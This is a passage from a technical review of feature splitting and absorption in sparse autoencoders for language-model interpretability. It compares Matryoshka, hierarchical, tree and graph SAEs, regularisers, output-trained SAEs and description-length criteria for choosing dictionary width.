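However, the widest dictionary in this table also has four times as many active latents per text. When the researchers raised $k$ to 128 in the narrower dictionaries, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. They trained no wide dictionary with a small $k$, so there is no evidence that extra width alone would restore a lost parent.

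Other splits look more like corrections of errors. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary was active on the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. The 131,072-latent dictionary has separate latents for these. They are not subtypes of one concept, so losing the old latent is not a problem. Counting how many latents replace an old one therefore doesn't distinguish splits that lose a useful general concept from splits that separate concepts that the smaller dictionary had combined in one latent.

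### Why both results can hold

An L1 penalty favours a combined latent for "pet" and "cat" over separate ones, even when few other latents are active. A TopK SAE favours it only when places are scarce. If a text contains 60 features and $k$ is 128, "pet" and "cat" can both be active without displacing anything, but if $k$ is 32, they compete with other features for places. This predicts the return to splitting at low $k$.

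A large enough $k$ removes the penalty for using separate latents, but their advantage comes from limited width. Combinations of properties, such as colours and shapes, soon outnumber the properties themselves. While a dictionary still has features left to learn, giving each property its own latent is therefore better, because it leaves more latents for those features. Peng and colleagues' recovery theorems apply only when there are fewer latents than atomic features, and even in their simulations the widest dictionaries had exactly as many latents as features.

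Dorrell's limit, by contrast, describes a dictionary with more latents than it needs and a finite set of inputs. A finite set of vectors always fits on a finite number of rays, so one active latent per input can be enough. The uniqueness theorem requires texts so varied that no finite number of rays could cover them. A dictionary could therefore give every training input its own latent and still fail on new text.

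The atomic theory also rules out redundant latents by assuming that no small group of latents in the learned dictionary is close to linearly dependent. "Blue", "square" and "blue square" are linearly dependent, because a weighted sum of the first two gives the third. So are any three latents in the plane of a ring. The assumption therefore excludes any dictionary that contains a composed latent together with its parts, or the latents that tile a ring. Ordinary training does not enforce this assumption, and Dorrell's ideal dictionary consists largely of such latents once it is wide enough.

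There is a little evidence about what happens when a dictionary is larger than the number of true features. The SAEs that Bolik and colleagues trained on artificial data kept features separate even with room for every pair, so extra width does not always lead to more splitting. But those features occurred independently, while many cases of splitting involve features that nearly always occur together.

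Continuous features are harder to fit into a finite list. Peng and colleagues found twelve month latents in their widest Gemini dictionary and used them to study how the dates of a year are arranged. They argue that curved shapes can arise from the way ordinary features occur together, without any special arrangement of their directions. Rings are therefore compatible with the theory, but a larger dictionary might still have more than twelve month latents, which the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues allows.

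### What the embedding results leave open for language models

Peng and colleagues name the residual stream, the running vector that a language model passes from layer to layer, as a natural next test. An embedding summarises a whole text for comparison with other texts, whereas the residual stream has a separate vector for every token, which later layers use to predict the next token. The residual stream carries information about spelling, grammar and position as well as topic, so it may contain more features that always occur together or vary along a curve. Either kind of feature would make the theorems' assumptions less likely to hold.

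The evidence from language models so far suggests that splitting continues. Absorption increased with width in the Gemma dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested, and Claude's San Francisco latent kept splitting as far as the widest dictionary. Neither result refutes the atomic theory, because training penalised active latents in both cases. Peng and colleagues predict that the penalty on the Claude dictionaries was too strong, and that the San Francisco latents are molecules that share an atom for the region. If they are right, a weaker penalty and enough width should bring back one latent for San Francisco in general.

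Nobody knows $M$ or $K$ for a language model, so if a parent stays missing, a defender of the atomic theory can say that the dictionary was too narrow or allowed too few active latents. A more decisive experiment would train TopK dictionaries of increasing width on one layer, with the same generous $k$ throughout and a second seed at each width. The atomic theory predicts that general latents would survive or return as width grows. If they kept disappearing at several values of $k$ while reconstruction improved, the most natural explanation would be that the layer has no short list of atomic features to recover.

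## Training methods that keep broad and narrow latents together

The latent for words beginning with "a" reappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents per text, which suggests that splitting depends partly on how the SAE is trained. Several groups have tested this more directly by changing the training objective. If splitting decreases while the model, the text and the width stay the same, the old objective must have caused at least some of the splitting.

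The new objectives are all designed to preserve general latents while the dictionary also learns their subtypes, but they rely on different assumptions about how concepts are arranged.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a large dictionary that contains several smaller ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe it in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their main dictionary has 65,536 latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 latents form the smallest dictionary, and the next three contain the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation vector without help from later latents, and training minimises the sum of their errors:

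$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_n\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of five sizes and $\hat{x}_n$ is the reconstruction from the first $n$ latents. The full loss also has a term that revives dead latents, but it has no L1 penalty because sparsity comes from a BatchTopK rule.

A latent has the same activation in every reconstruction that includes it. Each of the first 2,048 latents therefore affects all five reconstruction errors, while each of the last 34,816 affects only one. If an early punctuation latent didn't activate on commas, the smaller dictionaries would reconstruct commas badly, because the comma latent comes later in the order and they don't include it. The design assumes that some concepts are more general than others and that the general ones belong in the small dictionaries, but it doesn't specify which latents are related.

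The punctuation example shows how the extra losses change the best dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has five latents for the four marks, and the smallest nested dictionary contains only the first latent. Both levels have an L1 penalty with λ = 0.5, to allow comparison with the earlier figures.

| First latent | Remaining latents | Loss, first latent alone | Loss, all latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
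| Commas | One for each other mark, one spare | 1.68 | 0.71 | 2.38 |
| Pure punctuation ($p$) | One for each subtype direction | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Average of the four marks | One for each mark's difference from the average | 1.31 | 0.99 | 2.30 |

An ordinary SAE counts only the loss with all latents, so it prefers the first row, where punctuation has split. A Matryoshka SAE minimises the sum and prefers the last row, where the first latent is active on every mark. (Training would again shrink the activations a little, but the last row would still have the lowest sum.)

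Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the same data order and training settings as a public collection of SAEs for that layer, and compared them with six other types from the collection. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate in the first-letter task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. Only the loss differed between these two, so the loss must be responsible for most of the splitting in this task.

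Using three nested dictionaries instead of five, or giving the inner ones less weight, increased absorption and made the Matryoshka SAE behave more like an ordinary one. As the width grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other types often got worse.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in Gemma's activations, slightly less than the ordinary SAE's 72%. At higher L0, replacing the activations with either SAE's reconstruction harmed Gemma's predictions about equally. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train.

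Matryoshka SAEs did not show the same benefits on models trained only on board games, where researchers can list features of the board in advance. They recovered these known features about as well as other SAEs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the chess model's activation space may be too small for so many active latents.

Another way to get a small dictionary from a large one is to rank an ordinary SAE's latents by their average squared activation and drop the lowest. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compared this pruning with Matryoshka training on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAE gave better reconstructions at each size, but the pruned SAE's latents were easier to interpret.

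### Small inner dictionaries blend features

In the punctuation example, the winning first latent contains a quarter of each subtype direction as well as the punctuation direction, because that lowers the error when no other latent can represent the subtypes. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging, which happens when a dictionary is too narrow to give correlated features their own latents.

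One experiment trained a single latent on two orthogonal features, where the second appeared in a fifth of the cases where the first did and never without it. The latent learned the first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second. A stronger L1 penalty made no difference, because the blended latent is active on the same inputs as a pure one would be. When the two features were negatively correlated instead, the latent learned the first feature minus some of the second.

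To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. If an old latent had blended in a feature, it should lose that component once the feature has its own latent. In Gemma 2 2B, the movement was largest for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, but it was still above chance level at 65,536. In one case, the new latent represented style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that moved most along its direction was one for "rel", an attribute that links style sheets and other files to a page.

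Widening a dictionary worsens absorption but reduces hedging. Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, since their inner dictionaries are in effect narrow SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats nested training as an incomplete fix and adds a way of selecting latents.

Absorption and hedging push the parent latent's encoder in opposite directions, so they can partly cancel. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, the SAE showed absorption when the inner loss had zero weight and hedging when the weight was very high. At a weight of 0.25, it recovered the features almost perfectly.

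On Gemma, Chanin and colleagues used five nested dictionaries and varied the ratio between the weights of neighbouring levels. A ratio of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level roughly a third of the outermost level's weight, reduced splitting more than equal weights or ordinary training did. Higher ratios scored better on one test of whether latents isolate single concepts, and they could not explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every parent and child, so some blending or absorption is likely to remain.

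### A small dictionary for each broad latent

A Matryoshka SAE keeps broad latents but does not record which narrow latents belong to them. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the links between broad and narrow latents into the SAE. It relies on earlier work suggesting that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a direction for "dog" and a vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs, and that the vectors for different breeds lie in a small subspace specific to "dog".

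The hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) has an ordinary TopK dictionary at the top level. Each top-level latent has its own dictionary of 16 or 64 sublatents, which can use only four or eight dimensions. The H-SAE runs this small dictionary only when the top-level latent is active, and then activates one sublatent. The loss includes the error of the full reconstruction plus a tenth of the error of the top level alone, which encourages top-level latents to be meaningful without their sublatents.

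This design removes the incentive to drop the parent. In the punctuation example, a comma would activate the punctuation latent and its comma sublatent, but only the punctuation latent would take up one of the $k$ places. The sublatent can't replace its parent because it is never active alone.

The H-SAE assumes that concepts form two levels and that the members of a category exclude each other. Punctuation marks fit this structure well, but Einstein fits less well because he belongs under both "German" and "scientist" and would need a sublatent in one family or a copy in each.

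On Gemma 2 2B, H-SAEs showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs, and their absorption rose more slowly with width. Muchane and colleagues also tested whether the latents depended on language by translating 1,000 English sentences and comparing the eight most active latents on the last token. In the H-SAE, an average of 4.2 of the eight differed between English and French, compared with 4.9 in an ordinary SAE.

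H-SAEs also reconstructed activations much better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. This comparison favours the H-SAE, though, because with $k$ set to 32 it can use 32 sublatents as well as 32 top-level latents. The extra computation is small, but the extra active latents probably explain some of the improvement.

### A tree learned during training

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows more levels. Each latent has at most one parent and can be active only when that parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the top level has to reconstruct the input alone, the top two levels have to reconstruct it together, and so on. Training also adjusts the tree by moving dead latents to parents that are often active or leave large errors.

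The level-by-level loss is needed because the activation rule alone is not enough to produce sensible families of latents. One latent in a Tree SAE responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It is also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so the activation rule alone would count a latent for those words as its child. Another latent has no clear meaning but is active on a fifth of all tokens, so it looks like the parent of almost any other latent.

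Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens where the child is active, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to resemble the probe's direction. The political latent fails this test because the time latent contributes little to its meaning.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had far more pairs that met both conditions than Matryoshka or ordinary SAEs. They matched Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption and reconstructed activations better. However, their training loss directly encourages pairs to meet the second condition, so the pair count is not a neutral comparison. Tree SAEs also have many dead latents, and some of their pairs still fail the second condition.

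### Penalising split latents without a tree

Jin and colleagues try to reduce splitting without specifying a hierarchy. Their penalty, cross-sample consistency regularization (C2R), compares how latents behave over a whole batch of tokens instead of one token at a time.

C2R pairs each latent $i$ with the latent $j(i)$ whose decoder direction is most similar. For a dictionary of $N$ latents, the penalty is

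$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|z_i\|_2 + \|z_{j(i)}\|_2\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s activations over the batch, $\|z_i\|_2$ is its Euclidean norm, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, or zero if the cosine is negative.

Dividing the same activity among several latents increases the sum of their L2 norms across tokens. A latent with an activation of 1 on each of 100 tokens has an L2 norm of 10. If four latents each activate at 1 on a different 25 of those tokens, each has a norm of 5, for a total of 20. The L1 penalty is 100 in both cases.

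In the punctuation example, the cosine matters even more than the lengths. In a batch with 25 of each mark, the four combined latents have a total length of 28.3, while a parent and four subtype latents have a total of 30, so the lengths alone would still favour the split. But the cosine between the combined latents is 0.5, so C2R penalises them, while the parent and subtype directions are at right angles and incur no penalty.

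C2R assumes that separate features have nearly perpendicular directions, and it treats similar directions as a sign of redundancy. If Bricken and colleagues were right that a network's true features form tight clusters, C2R would penalise those features too. Jin and colleagues accept that it may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. Their proof that the penalty discourages splitting requires the parent to be active enough on inputs where the child is inactive. This condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

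On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, adding the C2R penalty to a BatchTopK SAE reduced splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs reduced both further but reconstructed less well. Absorption fell steadily as the C2R penalty's weight increased, and reconstruction began to suffer only at the highest weight tested. The C2R results are further evidence that the objective causes some of the splitting, from a method that doesn't use nested dictionaries.

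### Latents with several parents

A "blue square" latent belongs under both "blue" and "square", so it doesn't fit in a tree, where each latent has only one parent. Such cases seem to be common. When Bussmann and colleagues traced latents across ordinary SAEs of different widths, they often found several parents for one latent and kept only the best match to make the diagram readable.

In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) let each latent have no parent, one parent or several. Their adaptive graph SAE infers a graph from the current latents, then trains the latents further with an added loss term that measures how well they fit the graph. It repeats these two steps until neither the latents nor the graph changes much.

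A set of parents has to meet three conditions:

1. All the parents are active on most of the child's tokens.
2. The parents' combined contribution to the reconstruction resembles the child's.
3. The child still reduces the error when its parents are already included.

The method evaluates whole sets of latents because two latents can explain a child together when neither does so alone. It also reverses absorption by moving the part of a child's direction that matches its parents back into the parents. Doing this once in a trained SAE reduced the average absorbed share of the first-letter signal from 42% to 28%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

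On artificial data with 24 features, a third of which had two parents, the adaptive graph SAE found every correct set of parents and rejected all 32 decoys. An ordinary SAE also recovered all 24 features, so recovering features is not enough to show how they are related.

In Gemma 2 2B, about 65% of the latents had neither a parent nor a child. Of those with a parent, 24% had more than one. Some of the isolated latents may be due to strict thresholds, but they are still a reason to doubt designs that assign every latent to a family.

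One latent with three parents responds to mentions of the appellant in a court case. Its parents respond to phrases about appeals, to words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and to the parties in a lawsuit. The child is active on 98.7% of the tokens where all three parents are active, so it could also be a composed latent that mostly indicates that all three are active. It still reduces the reconstruction error on those tokens a little further, by about 6% of the error with no latents.

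Shen and colleagues checked samples of these links on text not used to build the graph. About 70% passed tests of predictive reliability, added information and meaning, compared with 41% for a graph fitted afterwards to an ordinary SAE. The first two tests resemble the conditions used to build the graph, so the test of meaning is more independent. For that test, a language model judged whether each link made sense, without being told which method had produced it. The adaptive graph SAE's lead was smaller there, at 77% against 69% for links with one parent and 75% against 58% for links with several.

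### How good are the learned hierarchies?

Low absorption doesn't guarantee a sensible hierarchy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements, based on research into taxonomies and SAEs:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can recognise the concept behind each latent |
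| Abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | The children of one parent have related meanings |
| Activation implication | The parent is active whenever the child is |
| Activation dominance | The parent is usually at least as active as the child |
| Frequent refinement | When the parent is active, at least one child often is too |
| Conditional correlation | The parent tends to be more active when its children are |

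They tested six types of SAE on image representations from CLIP (which learns from images paired with text), DINOv2 (which learns from images alone) and Gemma 4. For all but the H-SAE, which has a built-in hierarchy, they inferred parent-child links from how often latents were active together on 500,000 images. They then scored the links on another 500,000. To judge whether a child was more specific than its parent, they measured how similar the images that activated each latent were to one another.

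Even the ordinary TopK SAE learned the beginnings of a hierarchy. On CLIP, about a third of its latents belonged to families, with children that were mostly more specific than their parents and similar to each other. But children were rarely active with their parents, and the strengths of their activations matched poorly.

Methods designed to produce hierarchies improved some scores and worsened others. The Matryoshka design with nested dictionary sizes had more consistent activations, but its latents were mostly broad, and children were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance. A version that nests sparsity levels instead did better and was the only one with many latents below the second level. The H-SAE's children were active only with their parents, as its design guarantees, but they were usually broader than their parents or had no clear meaning.

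The H-SAE result contrasts with Muchane and colleagues' text examples, such as a marriage latent with sublatents for divorce and engagement. They chose those examples for display and did not score the meaning of the whole hierarchy, so H-SAEs may work better on text, or the examples may be unusually good.

Grandien and colleagues also identify a soft form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Matryoshka SAEs are still prone to it, and the punctuation table suggests why. The loss with all latents still favours combining parent and child, while the inner losses favour keeping them separate, so training may end with the child taking over only part of the parent's contribution.

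The main patterns were similar for all three image models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to how SAEs are trained. They suggest a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one whose activations are inconsistent. Their scores use image similarity as a stand-in for human judgement, and most of the hierarchies depend on their method for inferring links.

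### The designer's hierarchy or the model's?

A hierarchy imposed in training may come from the designer rather than the model. Training on activations alone can't settle this, because a Matryoshka SAE could find a broad punctuation latent in both of the networks with identical punctuation activations, even though one has no general punctuation feature. The H-SAE had a related problem on images, where its latents obeyed the imposed activation rule but didn't form meaningful families.

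One reply is that no SAE is neutral. Muchane and colleagues note that earlier work found standard SAE designs already make assumptions about the geometry of concepts. An ordinary SAE has no built-in structure among its latents, and its training penalizes each active one, which favours splitting whether or not the network has a general concept. This is a reason to reject the suggestion that ordinary SAEs show the model as it is, but it isn't evidence that the hierarchical alternative is right.

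Designers choose the form of the hierarchy, but training determines its content. In a Matryoshka SAE trained on CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a "pool" latent above latents for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. A designer would be unlikely to group these, but CLIP learned from text as well as images, so the shared word probably explains the grouping. The links that Shen and colleagues fitted to an ordinary SAE also support this, since more than half of them made sense even though that SAE's training didn't require a hierarchy.

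Tests on artificial data are less helpful here because they score a dictionary against the features that researchers put into the data. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary can differ from those features and still describe the model correctly. For example, a network trained on those features might combine a parent and child feature, and a dictionary that separated them would then misdescribe the network.

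Shen and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by changing latents inside Gemma. Removing the leading latent for each first letter had a 21% larger average effect on Gemma's output with the adaptive graph SAE than with an ordinary one, and adding the latent had a 14% larger effect. The adaptive graph SAE's leading latent therefore captures more of what Gemma uses to identify the letter. But researchers already knew that Gemma represents first letters, so the experiment doesn't show whether broad latents for less familiar concepts also correspond to something the model uses.

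## What split latents do in the model and how a width is chosen

Experiments inside the model can also show whether sibling latents mark a real distinction. If the latents for commas and question marks change the model's predictions in different ways, the split reflects a difference in how the model treats the two marks. If they have the same effect, the split may only help the SAE lower its loss. The base64 letter and digit latents had different effects, but researchers have rarely checked other siblings.

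### Comparing the effects of siblings

Suvorikova and colleagues define the causal similarity of two latents by removing each in turn, comparing the resulting changes in the model's output on every input, and averaging over inputs. This measure doesn't work for siblings, because removing a latent that is already off changes nothing. Two latents that are never active together therefore have a causal similarity of zero, even if they do exactly the same thing on their own inputs.

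Their analysis does point to a better measure. If the output depends linearly on the activations, causal similarity is the product of two factors. One is the similarity of the latents' activations. The other is

$$\cos(J d_j,\; J d_k)$$

where the matrix $J$ turns a change in activations into a change in output. This factor compares what two directions do to the output, whether or not the latents are ever active together. In the punctuation example, the comma and question-mark latents have a decoder cosine of 0.5. If later layers respond only to the shared direction $p$, both latents have the same effect and the factor is 1. If later layers ignore $p$ and respond to each subtype in an unrelated way, it is 0. An SAE trained on the activations would be the same in both cases.

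In a real model $J$ changes from input to input, so swapping one latent for another would be a more direct test. At a comma token, researchers could replace the comma latent's contribution with an equally strong one from the question-mark latent, then check whether the model predicts what usually follows a question. The position latents in GPT-2, whose separate roles remain untested, would be a good place to start.

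A small amount of newer evidence comes from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found two latents in a Gemma Scope transcoder that both respond to a pattern similar to a single neuron's and follow its response curve with some offset. The model has one neuron where the dictionary has two latents, which suggests that the dictionary introduced the split. But such cases were rare in Gemma Scope, and the two latents and the neuron may all lie on the same continuous feature.

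### SAEs trained on the model's output

An ordinary SAE's loss counts every difference between activation vectors, including differences that later layers ignore. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead replaced GPT-2 small's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and penalised the difference between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones. They kept the L1 penalty. Because such an SAE could produce the right output through unusual computations in the later layers, they also trained a second version that has to reproduce the activations of all later layers.

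All three types started with 46,080 latents. Braun and colleagues compared SAEs that harmed GPT-2's predictions by similar amounts:

| Training target | L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAEs trained on output need at most about half as many active latents as the ordinary SAE, so many of the ordinary SAE's latents evidently help with reconstruction more than with prediction.

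Braun and colleagues estimated splitting by measuring the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, since latents split from the same feature tend to have similar directions. The average was 0.166 higher in the ordinary SAE than in the one trained on output alone, and 0.04 higher than in the one also trained on later layers. They take the lower averages as a sign that these two SAEs split features less. The 0.04 difference deserves more weight, because the SAEs trained on output alone learned quite different latents from one seed to the next, while the other two types were fairly stable.

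Within each type, however, directions became more similar as the number of live latents fell. By their own measure this means more splitting in smaller dictionaries, yet they describe it as "less feature splitting". They suggest that similarity may depend more on sparsity or on how well the SAE preserves predictions than on the number of latents. Sparsity is a plausible cause because a stronger penalty favors folding a parent into its children, which in the punctuation example raises the cosine between siblings from 0 to 0.5. If so, the difference between the types is harder to dismiss, because the SAEs trained on output had less similar directions despite their lower L0.

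The SAE trained on output and later layers splits some features less than the ordinary SAE does, and others more. The ordinary SAE has separate latents for "led by", "killed by" and "Directed by", while the other SAE has latents that respond to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. In another group, whose latents raise the scores of words that open a new sentence, the ordinary SAE has 67 latents and the other has three. At least some of the 67 have different effects. One is active on full stops in technical text and promotes words like "Additionally", while another is active on full stops in recipes and promotes words like "Then". Some of the splits missing from the other SAE may therefore be useful for prediction. For tokens that mark the start of a new document, the ordinary SAE has two latents and the other has 48.

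The clearest example of wasted latents comes from layer 10, where the ordinary SAE has 593 latents that point partly away from one direction and the other SAE has two. When Braun and colleagues replaced the activations along this direction with values from other texts, at every token except the first, GPT-2's output hardly changed. The 593 latents have no common theme, so they are not siblings in the usual sense, but they show that an ordinary SAE can devote latents to variation that the model barely uses.

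Training on output should remove a split only when the difference between siblings doesn't matter to later layers. A single latent for $p$ would be enough if those layers ignored the type of punctuation mark, but if they used it, the L1 penalty would still favour the split. A split that remains after this training is therefore some evidence that the model uses the distinction.

### Selecting latents by influence

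Another approach keeps the reconstruction loss but changes which latents can be active. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, modified a TopK SAE so that it ranks latents by

$$f_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot g|\big)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the model's prediction loss, which gives the direction in activation space that changes the loss fastest. A latent with a modest activation can now beat a stronger one if its direction has more influence on the prediction. When Olmo and colleagues added latents' directions to GPT-2's activations, those from the gradient SAE raised the probability of their associated tokens more than five times as much, on average, as those from an ordinary TopK SAE.

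These SAEs split more by the nearest-neighbour measure, with a higher average cosine than either TopK SAEs or SAEs trained on output. The crowding was also concentrated in influential directions. Latents with the closest neighbours had 38% more influence on the loss than those with the most distant ones, compared with 8% more for the TopK SAE and 54% more for the SAE trained on output. These estimates are based on 30 latents per group.

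Olmo and colleagues leave open whether this crowding is harmful splitting. It could mean that the model makes fine distinctions in its most important directions. But two latents with large effects may have the same effect, and this is more likely the closer their directions are. The test measures how strongly each latent affects the loss but doesn't compare the effects of neighbouring latents.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* trains a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents, scores each candidate latent by multiplying its activation by its influence on the prediction loss, and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score. It then trains a new SAE, carrying over only the encoder patterns of the kept latents. After seven rounds of this, 197 latents had survived both of the last two selections. New SAEs continued to use the patterns of these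 latents, but an SAE given 197 random patterns almost stopped using them.

This shows that a small set of latents can remain useful through retraining, but not that the discarded ones were redundant. All the candidates came from the smallest nested dictionary and the set already kept, so most narrow latents were never considered. The scoring rule also disadvantages split latents. It uses each latent's 99th percentile over sampled tokens, so any latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero under the formula as written. A parent active on 2% of tokens could qualify, but its four children, each active on 0.5%, could not, even if their effects were very different.

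### Working with a concept that has split

Splitting makes a concept harder to study, whatever the resulting latents do in the model. Suppose a concept splits into four equally common latents that cover it without overlap. A probe that uses one of them has no false positives but finds only a quarter of the cases, for an F1 of 0.4. Removing that latent from the model affects the same quarter, so the average effect over all cases is about a quarter of the effect of removing the whole concept. Someone who did not know about the other three latents might conclude that the model hardly uses the concept.

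For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds a latent's direction to the activations instead of removing the latent. This can reveal an effect even when other latents carry the same information. But the added vector pushes the model into states it may never reach on its own, and researchers choose the vector's strength by convention.

Makelov and colleagues measured how many latents must be changed to edit a property in GPT-2's task of naming the recipient. Swapping one averaged direction for another was enough to change the position property. With SAEs trained only on prompts for this task, the edit was also possible but took more latents, within the limit of six. With SAEs trained on general text, it often required changing 32 or more latents, which sometimes replaced almost the whole reconstruction. Splitting is probably not the only cause, since these general SAEs did no better than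 task-specific SAEs with random, untrained decoder directions.

Researchers who trace a model's computation have to deal with split latents on every prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses transcoder latents to draw a graph of the steps from a prompt to the next token. Each node is an active latent, a token, an output or a reconstruction error, and each link shows how strongly one node directly affects another. Removing unimportant nodes shrinks the graph about tenfold and loses only 20% of the behaviour it explains, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links can remain. The paper's simplified diagrams therefore combine similar latents into one box. In a graph for completing the acronym "NDAG", for example, the latents for the word "Digital" share a box, which leads to a box of latents that promote the letter "D".

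These groups are called supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that making them by hand can take one to two hours per graph. In 15 graphs annotated by people, the average supernode had about five latents. Patel and colleagues had a language model group the latents using written descriptions of them. They tested this method on 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires identifying Texas before answering Austin. The method found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Turning these supernodes off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely.

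The supernodes therefore matter as groups, but this doesn't show that their members are interchangeable. A supernode can also include latents from different layers, so its size isn't a count of siblings. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) proposes that latents that often share a supernode have the same role in the model. Its examples look sensible, such as a group that helps recognise an opening bracket, but sharing a supernode is only a reason to test for a common role.

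How finely to group latents also depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, Patel and colleagues' instructions allow latents for neighbouring southern states to form one supernode and Texas latents a separate one. A question about Atlanta would require grouping the same latents differently. On arithmetic, their method's labels were too coarse to show how the model calculates.

### Choosing a width by description length

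Reconstruction keeps improving as dictionaries grow, so it can't say when to stop. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest fixing the acceptable error and choosing the SAE that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Imagine sending the activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the message has to state which latents are active and how strongly. If each strength takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $D$ latents, the message needs at most about

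$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. A wider dictionary can reach the same error with fewer active latents, but it needs a longer label for each one. A GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Doubling the width adds one bit to each label, so it shortens the message only if L0 falls below about 62 at the same error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this SAE with two extremes. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a latent for every possible 128-token sequence has an L0 of 1, and they calculate that its message takes 13,993 bits. But they multiplied the two terms in the formula instead of adding them, and the correct result is about 2,006 bits. The SAE's message is still the shortest, though the comparison slightly favors the SAE because its reconstruction is imperfect.

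A dictionary that memorises its training data looks even better. With one latent for each of a billion training tokens, a label takes 30 bits and the whole message takes 37. Counting the bits needed to send the dictionary itself rules this out. Ayonrinde and colleagues include those bits in their definition but ignore them for large datasets. At 7 bits per number, each latent's direction takes 5,376 bits. Spread over a billion tokens, the dictionary adds 0.13 bits per token for the 25,000-latent SAE and 5,376 for the memorising one. Requiring a low error on new text would also rule out memorising. Unlike the L1 loss, the criterion therefore gives a reason to stop well before one latent per input.

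It also gives a rule for individual splits. Suppose "blue" and "square" each occur in 10% of inputs. The dictionary can have two latents, one for each property. Or it can have three that are never active together, for "blue square", "blue but not square" and "square but not blue". Stating whether a latent is active takes $H(p)$ bits on average, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which it is active and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$.

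| Inputs that are both blue and square | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, but it shortens the description only when the properties usually occur together.

Whether splitting a parent latent into its children shortens the description depends on the code. Suppose 10% of inputs are animals and half of those are birds. Separate latents for birds and for other animals take 0.573 bits. A latent for all animals and another for birds take 0.755 bits if the code describes each independently, so splitting is shorter. If the code instead describes the bird latent only when the animal latent is active, they take 0.569 bits, and keeping the parent is slightly shorter. Description length therefore favours general latents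 when the hierarchy is built into the code, as it is in the hierarchical SAE.

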